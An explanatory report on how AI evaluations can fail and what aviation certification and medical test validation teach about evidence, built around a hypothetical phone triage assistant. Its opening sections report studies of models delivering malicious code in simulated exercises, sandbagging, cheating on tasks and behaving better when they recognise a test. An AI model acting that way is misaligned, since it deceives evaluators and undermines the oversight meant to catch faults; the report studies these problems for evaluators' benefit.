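Järviniemi and colleagues then built a broader test of 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Mythos 5, which is known to have the fault, tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, so this test does detect it. To check its own evaluations in the same way, the health line could save every version of the assistant that makes a serious mistake on a real call and see whether the next evaluation flags it.

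### Weak elicitation

*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to get a model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a task only because nobody asked in the right way, so elicitation matters when testers want to conclude that a model can't do something harmful. If the assistant refuses a tester's three requests for a dose of a prescription drug, it may still give one to a caller who keeps trying for an hour.

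In January 2024, Apollo Research described how two models had traded the top score on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Google's Gemini Ultra had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-4 with the help of a new way of generating answers. Days later, Microsoft published a new prompting technique that put GPT-4 narrowly back in front, which showed that GPT-4's earlier score was not the limit of its ability.

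UK AISI reported in 2026 that evaluations usually cap how much computing an AI agent can use, and that raising the cap changes both its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Testers who report that a model can't do something should therefore also report how hard they tried to get it to succeed, including how much computing they allowed.

Testers can sometimes bring out an ability without knowing whether the model was hiding it. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct example of the task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model in their study. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. That matters little to someone who only needs to know what the model can do.

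### Models that recognise the test

*Test recognition*, which researchers call evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. If a model behaves better when it recognises an alignment test, the test is less likely to detect a fault, and this can't be seen from the score alone.

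Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently say whether the Anthropic models that followed Mythos 5 were better aligned or better at recognising the test. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models raised it much more often.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that its tools' responses were fabricated. It might have behaved differently in a real exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their replay of the July incident because they could not be confident in the results.

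A model can also get a clean score because the test makes an attack impractical. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles, such as services it couldn't reach. Opus 5.5 also scored zero, but it mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. The two models might score differently on a test with fewer obstacles.

In an earlier set of tests, UK AISI found that Opus 4.7 never actively continued an attempt to sabotage safety research, whereas Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time. AISI warned that these figures were hard to interpret because models can recognise when they are being tested and because the tests covered a limited range of misbehaviour.

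To measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, testers can run the same task with and without a statement that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports this comparison for a task that tempts models to cheat. Telling Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34% to 7% of runs. Cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

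These figures come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they held generally, a test that Fable 5.2 always recognised would show about a fifth of its usual cheating (7% / 34%). If it recognised the test half the time, the measured rate would be about 20% (0.5 × 34% + 0.5 × 7%). The true rate could be higher than 34%, since the model may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the statement.

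Developers rarely publish a comparison of how a model behaves when it does and doesn't recognize a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic judged test recognition to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether recognition made those choices better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the audit's results for it.

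The crime laboratories' remedy may help here. Once the assistant is taking calls with a nurse checking its advice, volunteers with scripted symptoms could call the usual number at normal times. Their calls would have to sound like real ones, and staff would need a way to stop an ambulance from being sent.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test can also stop being informative because models have become too good at it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate comes from a curve much like the one for cracks, with task length in place of crack length. To locate the halfway point, METR needs tasks that the model fails. A crack trial with only long cracks would have the same weakness, because inspectors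 would find them all and the trial wouldn't show where their performance drops.

In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that its suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. It then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A regulator who wanted extra safeguards for any model above 24 hours couldn't have told whether Opus 4.6 needed them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the test was nearly saturated and had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. By April, Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that METR's chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete.

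METR has since added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented evidence on public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR now also uses tasks that call for judgement and that people have to score, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks therefore solve part of the problem, but disagreements between raters then affect the measurement.

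Safety tests become outdated. If every new version of the triage assistant passes, the versions may be good, or the test may check only for faults that the developer has already fixed. The health line can find out by planting a new fault in the current version and running the test again.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the mismatch between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in practice. The gap widens when models outgrow the tests, when evaluators fail to draw out a model's full abilities, and when models recognize that they are being tested. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a detection rate measured on last year's models still holds for this year's.

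### Declaring the assumptions

Evaluators often can't measure how often their tests catch a fault that is there, so *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers at least state their assumptions. The paper is about tests that developers use to argue that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI.

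The argument that an existing model can't cause harm because it fails the test tasks depends on three assumptions: that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that a model failing the test tasks would also fail at the harmful task they stand for, and that the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. Predictions about future models need further assumptions, for instance that milder abilities will appear before the dangerous ones, early enough to serve as a warning and let someone stop development.

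Under the proposal, developers would publish these assumptions and their justifications, unless doing so would be dangerous, and outside experts would review them. Regulators could halt development, and some deployments, if the evaluations revealed unacceptable danger or the justifications were missing or inadequate. For high-risk systems, the experts would have to judge that the assumptions held "with very high probability". Barnett and Thiergart would still run evaluations without such justification, but nobody could cite the results as proof of safety.

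They think some assumptions are easier to justify when the danger is a person misusing the model. Evaluators can then give themselves advantages that the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. If they still can't get the model to help with the harmful task, an ordinary user probably can't either. For a model that might cause harm on its own, they say it is unclear how to show that the evaluators had reached the limit of its abilities.

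The main objection is that if nobody can currently justify the assumptions, a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to halt the development of high-risk systems at once, whatever the evaluations found. A developer who tested carefully would then gain nothing over one who didn't. "Very high probability" also has no number attached, so two competent reviewers could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

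Supporters can reply that a developer who can't show that a test would reveal danger shouldn't offer a pass as evidence of safety. This is right about the evidence, but whether development should stop also depends on the possible harm, the other safeguards and the drawbacks of waiting.

Developers and evaluators can declare their assumptions without accepting the halt. Haskins, Saurous and colleagues (2026) at METR set out the claims that must hold for a monitor to block dangerous actions by AI agents during tests, along with the evidence for each claim and the remaining gaps. A similar list for the triage assistant might record that the evaluators found nearly all the faults they had planted in calls from adults, but had never tried calls that go through an interpreter.

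## How aviation matches evidence to the consequences of failure

An evaluator who has listed the gaps in a test still has to decide which to close before the system is deployed. Aviation authorities base this decision on how much harm a failure could do. A reading light and a flight-control computer may both run software, but the manufacturer must supply far more evidence for the computer. Engineers call the required degree of rigour an *assurance level*.

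### From hazard to certificate

Before an airliner can carry passengers, an authority must certify its design. This is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. The manufacturer's engineers begin by listing each system's functions. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped or went wrong, and whether the crew would notice. Doing the same for the triage assistant would identify at least three hazards: it doesn't answer, it sends a healthy caller to hospital, or it tells a caller having a heart attack to stay at home. The last is worse than not answering, because a caller who gets no answer will probably ring someone else.

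The engineers then classify each failure by its worst credible effect. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously the manufacturer must develop any software that could cause it. The table gives the usual values for large airliners and the number of objectives at each software level under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software since 2011.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
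|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
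| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

Regulators derived the strictest limit from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them, which limits each to one per billion flight hours.

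The health line could set its own limit the same way. If its nurses miss 1 emergency in 1,000 and it allows the assistant a tenth of that rate, the limit is 1 in 10,000. If the assistant can fail in ten different ways, dividing the limit equally allows each 1 in 100,000.

After assigning a level, the developers have to meet its objectives, many of which concern traceability. Each requirement for the aircraft leads to requirements for a system, then for its software, and finally to particular lines of code. Reviewers also trace lines of code back to requirements, because code that serves no requirement may do something nobody wanted.

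Other objectives say how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. At Level C, they must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways, and at Level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program sends an ambulance if a caller has chest pain and is either over 40 or short of breath. Four tests are enough for Level A:

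- a 50-year-old with chest pain and normal breathing, who should get an ambulance
- the same person without chest pain, who shouldn't
- a 30-year-old with chest pain and normal breathing, who shouldn't
- the same 30-year-old short of breath, who should

Engineers then test the software in its system and the system in the aircraft. After the authority approves the design, manufacturers and airlines report failures that occur in service, and the authority can order changes or ground the fleet.

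### Why software has objectives instead of a failure rate

A manufacturer can measure how often a pump design fails as pumps wear out. Software fails because of mistakes rather than wear, and it fails whenever it receives an input that triggers one. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the standards for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead require a rigorous process for finding and correcting errors. The severity of a failure determines both the probability limit for the hardware and the assurance level for the software.

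Engineers could in principle measure how often inputs that trigger a software failure turn up, but they can't test for long enough to show a rate below one in a billion hours. Level A therefore means that the developers have met 71 objectives and that regulators accept this as a reason to rely on the software, not that anyone has measured such a rate.

The safety record of airliners suggests that the approach works, although nobody knows how much each objective contributes. But DO-178C is mostly about whether software meets its requirements, so if the requirements rest on a mistaken view of the hazards, developers can meet every objective and still build something dangerous.

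### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail, because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. In both accidents, a false reading from one sensor set off MCAS, which then did what its requirements specified.

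The mistake was in the hazard assessment, where Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it by pulling on the control column, and then re-trim the aircraft or follow a memorised procedure. The classification made it look acceptable for MCAS to depend on one sensor. Boeing couldn't have used that design if it had classified the hazard as catastrophic, because aviation's safety principles don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

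When Boeing tested in a simulator how pilots would react, its engineers moved the tail directly instead of feeding in a false sensor reading. In the accidents, the false reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The accident crews therefore faced several problems at once, rather than the single one the test pilots had, and didn't know that the problems had a common cause.

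MCAS could also activate again five seconds after a pilot corrected it, and on the first flight it did so more than 20 times. Boeing had reasoned that repeated activations were no worse than a single one because the pilot would correct each one. It had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing had a warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result catastrophic, according to the House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes. Boeing later increased the maximum distance MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

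Monitoring in service didn't prevent the second crash either. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing left MCAS as it was. The FAA had already reminded pilots of the procedure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came three months later. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and activates only once each time they show a steep angle.

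The health line makes a similar assumption when it relies on a nurse to catch the assistant's mistakes. Playing her recordings of bad advice in a quiet room is like moving the tail directly. If a phone network fault garbles the calls, the assistant may make more mistakes just as callers start repeating themselves and the queue grows. A realistic test would garble the calls and have the nurse handle all the effects at once.

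### When a tool does the checking

The software tools that developers use to write and check code can also make mistakes. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, covers their *qualification*, which means showing that a tool is dependable enough for its job. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output.

DO-330 sets five grades of qualification for software tools. A tool that generates code for Level A software needs the strictest, because it can put an error into the aircraft. A tool that checks test results can only miss an error that is already there, so it usually needs the lightest. If the developers of Level A or B software also use its results to justify skipping another check, it needs the next grade up.

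An AI judge that reads the assistant's calls and decides whether the advice was safe is a checking tool. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI tools. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if they rely on the output without such verification. If doctors reread every call, the judge may not need qualification. If they reread only the calls it flags, nobody checks the calls it clears, and the health line has to show that the judge rarely clears unsafe advice. The health line would need even stronger evidence to cite the judge's results as a reason to drop the nurse.

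To qualify the judge, the health line would write down which errors the judge must catch and on what kinds of call, then show that it catches them in the setup the staff will use. It would record the model's version, the prompt and the settings, and reconsider the qualification whenever any of them changed. The lightest grade of qualification requires no evidence of how the toolmaker built the tool, so the lack of a full understanding of language models wouldn't rule out the judge.

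An AI judge would cause two other problems. DO-178C's predecessor allowed only tools that always give the same output for the same input, which language models often don't do even with the randomness turned off. An AI judge's requirements are also harder to state exactly. A conventional checking tool can be required to "report every line of code that no test has run", but "report unsafe medical advice" is open to interpretation, as the three psychiatrists showed when they rated the same answers differently.

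Aviation authorities may soon face this problem themselves. Daleo (2026) reports in *Bedford* that the FAA's administrator said in November that the agency was exploring AI to help certify new kinds of aircraft. If its engineers rely on the AI to read material they no longer read themselves, someone will have to qualify the AI.

### Where machine learning breaks the scheme

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, issued in July 2024, states that the industry "lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI". The FAA calls the roadmap a living document, but the first version still appears to be the latest.

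The central difficulty is traceability, the ability to link each part of a system to the requirement it serves. In conventional software, an engineer can point to the line of code that carries out a requirement and explain why it is there. A neural network instead learns a large set of numbers, called weights, from examples. The FAA describes a network with thousands of weights used in simple arithmetic that nobody can trace to a higher-level requirement. Today's large language models have billions of weights. No one can point to the ones that make the triage assistant ask about breathing, or show that the others do nothing unwanted.

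Code coverage tests also lose their meaning. A typical network runs the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, so a single phone call can run nearly every line of the program. Testers of the health line could report full coverage after one call and still know almost nothing about how it would handle the next. Engineers also normally list the ways a part can fail and work out the effects of each, but the FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a learned system's abnormal behaviour.

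Error rates matter more for learned components than for conventional software, where engineers can correct the code when they find a wrong answer. A network goes into service with some errors that its developers expect but can't list. Pai therefore expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a numerical limit for learned components, and shows how to derive the limit for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign.

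The system's camera sends images to a neural network that detects the signs. Losing the warning is a minor hazard because the pilots are also watching for signs, so the limit is one loss per 1,000 flight hours. Dividing this limit among the system's parts leaves the learned component an allowance of 2 in 10,000. The component checks 12 images in a row and confirms a sign if enough of them show one.

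Suppose the component needs the network to detect a sign in at least six of the 12 images, and the network misses the sign in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the component will overlook about 5 signs in 100,000, well within the allowance. But all 12 images come from a second or two of video, so the same glare could hide the sign in every one. If that happens to 1 sign in 1,000, the component misses five times as many signs as allowed. A good score on single images therefore doesn't show that the system is safe.

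For some problems, engineers can check every answer. Collision-avoidance systems can look up their advice in a table, but the full table is far too big for an aircraft's computer. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to reproduce the tables of two simplified systems. They checked each network against every entry and stored the entries it got wrong, at most 3% in the best designs, in a small table that overrides the network. Together, the network and the small table were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for one system and more than ten times smaller for the other, and they reproduced every entry correctly.

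This works because the big table already contains the correct answer to every question it covers. The guarantee doesn't extend to situations between the table's entries. Nobody could write such a table for phone calls, so the triage assistant can't get this kind of proof.

### Starting where failure does little harm

The FAA has no method for critical systems, so it proposes to begin with functions whose failure would be minor and move to more critical ones as experience grows. It also relies on what it calls the *safety continuum*, the idea that society expects more safety from a scheduled airline than from an experimental aircraft or a small drone. Level D may therefore be enough for software that could make a small drone lose control, but it never would be for similar software in an airliner.

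The plan has a practical advantage because about 3,000 failure-free hours are enough to show that a system meets the limit for minor failures. It also lets regulators and companies learn which kinds of evidence are useful while mistakes still do little harm.

Experience with minor functions doesn't prove that a system is reliable enough for critical ones. A million hours without a failure would support an upper limit of about 3 failures per million hours, which is 3,000 times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. A system used for minor functions may also operate in easier conditions than a critical one.

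The FAA distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service. It can assess a system that has finished learning before approval and reassess each update. It treats systems that keep learning as a research topic, because the system in flight may no longer be the one that was approved. In 2024 the FAA thought that internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, and that methods for systems that keep learning would take longer.

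A low-risk label is reliable only if the hazard assessment behind it is sound. In September 2026 the FAA introduced SMART, an AI-supported air traffic planning tool that identifies likely congestion and helps staff draw up schedules, around Washington, D.C. On November 10 it extended the tool to all 22 US air route control centres. In *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*, Ryan (2026) reports that 24 House Democrats asked for evidence that the FAA had validated SMART before the rollout, and for its plans in case the software fails.

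The FAA notes that SMART doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system, which is a good reason to require less evidence than for a tool that does. But this doesn't address what happens if planners come to depend on SMART's schedules and it produces a bad one on a busy day. The FAA also said that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes. That describes a benefit, but even if all 180 flights went perfectly, they would only rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 60. The lawmakers' letter shows only that they hadn't seen proof of validation, so the FAA may have done it.

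### The rules at the end of 2026

Europe has gone further towards binding rules. In November 2025, EASA formally proposed general requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them under their supervision. According to EASA, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it deliberately limits how critical AI systems may be at first and doesn't permit learning during operation in certified environments. Developers would instead retrain a system offline and introduce the new version through a controlled process.

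120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a site about drone rules, lists four exclusions: systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that learn in service, some combinations of different AI techniques, and AI tools that verify other work without an independent human check. The last exclusion would cover an AI judge used without such a check.

These rules aren't in force. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

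EASA is developing its approach to more advanced systems in a non-binding concept paper. EASA (2026) released a draft of the paper's third issue in June and took comments until August 12. The draft extends the paper to systems that learn by trial and error, systems that reason from explicit rules, and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise from a distance or not at all.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's guide to the draft's opening chapters, describes EASA's substitute for traceability. The developer specifies in detail the conditions in which the system should work, and then shows that the training data represent them and that the system copes with new cases within them. So instead of asking which requirement produced an output, a reviewer asks whether the system was operating in conditions the evidence covers.

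The draft would also let a system that makes flying safer overall drop one assurance level, unless its failure would be catastrophic. The argument for this is that a strict standard can keep out equipment that would save lives. The danger is that developers would use immature methods to estimate the lives saved, then use that estimate to avoid strengthening the results of those same methods. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI systems should meet the same standards as any other part of an aircraft, and that systems nobody can understand are unsuitable for safety-critical work.

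Industry is writing the detailed standard. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes a draft that covers only systems that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers may not use it for anything above Level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the bodies hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, now gives December 31, 2026 as the target, with reports on supporting information and worked examples due in mid-2027.

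Learned components have reached about the same level in practice. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with the usual assurance process up to Level C for selected uses, such as recognising runway signs, but that standard verification methods are insufficient above that level. These demonstrations don't amount to approval for airline service. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) builds a safety argument for a system at the higher Level A, but as a case study.

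Even below the cap, developers lack detailed instructions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives without regulatory guidance on which tools and methods would meet them.

Learned components limited to Level C can still be used in some critical functions. Aviation's standard for system development lets a manufacturer assign a lower level to one part if an independent part can prevent the same catastrophe. For example, a Level C neural network could steer the aircraft along a runway while a simple conventional program, developed to Level A, monitors the aircraft's position and takes over if it strays.

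The FAA asks why the backup shouldn't be used all the time if it can guarantee safety. One answer is that the backup may be safe but not very useful. A program that stops the aircraft whenever it leaves the centre line is safe enough at taxiing speed, but it can't take the aircraft to the gate. The health line's backup could be a fixed rule for chest pain, or the nurse if she listens to callers instead of reading the assistant's summaries.

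### Systems without a fixed function

Aviation's scheme starts with what a system is for, but a general-purpose language model has no single purpose. The same model may suggest a recipe in one conversation and a dose of insulin in the next. If a regulator set the assurance level by the worst possible use, even recipe suggestions would have to wait for evidence fit for a medical device, whereas setting it by typical use would leave the insulin advice with almost no scrutiny. According to mefby, EASA limits its draft to AI built for specific jobs and considers artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that could do any task, to be "outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

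A company that builds a product on such a model can still give the product a specific function. Aviation authorities approve a chip as part of equipment that does a particular job, without needing to know everything else the chip could do. mefby reports that EASA's draft would allow off-the-shelf language models on similar terms, with their criticality strictly limited and their performance carefully tested. The health line can likewise ask for evidence about how well the model triages adult callers and ignore its unrelated abilities.

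The comparison is weaker for keeping the model to its task. A caller can ask the triage assistant how many sleeping pills are safe to take, whereas nobody can persuade a braking computer to do a different task. The health line would have to treat straying from triage as a separate hazard, assign it a severity class, and test the safeguards meant to prevent it.

The developer of a general chatbot can't narrow the function this way without changing the product. It can instead start from harms, such as dangerous doses or help with a cyberattack, and require more evidence about the worse ones. This grades evidence by severity, as aviation does, but it can't be as complete, because users keep finding new things to do with a chatbot, whereas engineers can go through an aircraft's functions one by one. The developer therefore depends more on what it learns after release, and needs to decide beforehand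 which findings would make it withdraw the system. In aviation, for example, the 737 MAX kept flying even though the FAA had an estimate in December 2018 that there would be 15 more crashes.

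## How medicine moves from test accuracy to patient benefit

A test can detect a disease accurately and still leave patients no better off, for instance if no treatment exists or if the disease would have gone away by itself. Doctors therefore can't assume that an accurate test is useful. Aviation engineers seldom have to show that a working part is useful, because nobody doubts that an aircraft should stay in the air.

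### Three claims

Medical researchers expect a diagnostic test to meet three standards in turn. *Analytical validity* means that the test measures correctly, as when a meter reports the actual amount of sugar in a blood sample. *Clinical validity* means that the measurement corresponds to the condition, so that people with high readings have diabetes. *Clinical utility* means that patients do better when doctors use the test than when they don't, after counting any harm it causes.

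| Claim | For the triage assistant | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical validity | It records what callers say correctly and gives the same advice when it hears the same facts | Recordings of calls, compared with the assistant's notes, and repeat calls by volunteers |
| Clinical validity | The callers it sends to hospital need emergency care, and those it tells to stay at home don't | Hospital records and follow-up calls |
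| Clinical utility | Callers come to less harm than they would with the nurses alone | A comparison between callers assigned at random to the assistant or a nurse |

The assistant could recognise every emergency and still lack clinical utility. It might take four minutes longer than a nurse, which matters in a cardiac arrest. Callers might also ignore its advice. The Oxford volunteers got no clear benefit from using models that did well when tested alone.

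Cancer screening can find tumours without helping patients. In the 1980s, Japan began testing infants' urine for signs of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. The test found tumours, but large studies in Germany and Canada reported in 2002 that screening infants didn't reduce deaths. Many of the extra tumours would have disappeared without treatment, so some children had surgery or chemotherapy they didn't need. Japan ended its programme soon afterwards.

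### Steadier heartbeats, more deaths

A heart attack can leave a person with frequent extra heartbeats, and people who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, assuming this would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that assumption. Its researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

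Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths among patients whose heartbeats had responded as their doctors hoped. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

The extra beats were a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. The beats predicted death, but the drugs could cause fatal rhythms that a count of extra beats didn't capture.

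In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for a valid surrogate. If *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome, then

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing the treatment should not help us predict the outcome. The treatment must therefore affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Researchers can rarely prove this, so they usually collect many trials and check whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Blood pressure is a good surrogate for stroke because drugs that lower it in different ways have repeatedly reduced strokes. For serious diseases, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also accepts surrogates that are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and it generally requires a later trial to confirm the benefit.

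Hardly anyone has qualified benchmark scores as surrogates for real outcomes. Training language models to sound warmer violated Prentice's condition, because the models made more errors without scoring much worse on benchmarks. A correlation between scores and outcomes across many models wouldn't be enough to qualify the score, since extra heartbeats also correlated with death but were a poor surrogate for it. The health line's operators need to know whether changes that raise the assistant's score also reduce missed emergencies. The answer may differ between an update that adds medical knowledge and one that alters the assistant's tone.

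### An eye test with pass marks set beforehand

IDx-DR is an AI system that examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a person with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy, without a doctor reading the images. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it at ten US primary care practices on 900 people with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider images of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre graded these without seeing the system's results.

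The system's maker, IDx, paid for the trial. An outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept the images and results where IDx couldn't reach them. Nobody analysed the data part-way through, which ruled out stopping the trial when the results looked good.

The targets, which the researchers had discussed with the FDA beforehand, were 85% for sensitivity (catching the disease) and 82.5% for specificity (clearing people who don't have it). The system achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial doesn't show with confidence that the true figure is above 85%. The formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%.

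The researchers also reported that 73 of the 892 people who completed the procedures had no usable comparison, in 40 cases because the specialist centre's grading was incomplete. If the system had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

An almost identical system had missed 3% of cases on a laboratory dataset (a sensitivity of 97%). The system in the clinics missed 13%, about four times the share. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons. Novices took the clinic photographs, and the laboratory study probably had a less representative group of patients. The laboratory's experts also graded the same images the system was given, so they couldn't catch disease that only better images would show. The health line would make that last mistake if its doctors judged the assistant from the assistant's own notes.

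This is strong evidence of clinical validity. The trial didn't follow patients to see whether they kept their sight, so the case for clinical utility depends on other evidence. Researchers already knew that early detection and treatment prevent vision loss, and that fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a later randomised trial, ACCESS, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. People with a positive result must still see an eye doctor to benefit, so whether they do also needs to be checked.

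The FDA authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore) in April 2018 for adults aged 22 or over, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, its maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, and the company accepts liability for the system by contract. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new preregistered study that the company ran at eight practices when it paired a successor with a cheaper handheld camera. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three prospective trials of a rival system in more than 1,200 patients.

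### A sepsis alarm that hospitals adopted first

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had tested it adequately.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so guessing gives 0.5.

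The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. About one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis. Doctors had already started treating many of those patients, and the model identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients it flagged.

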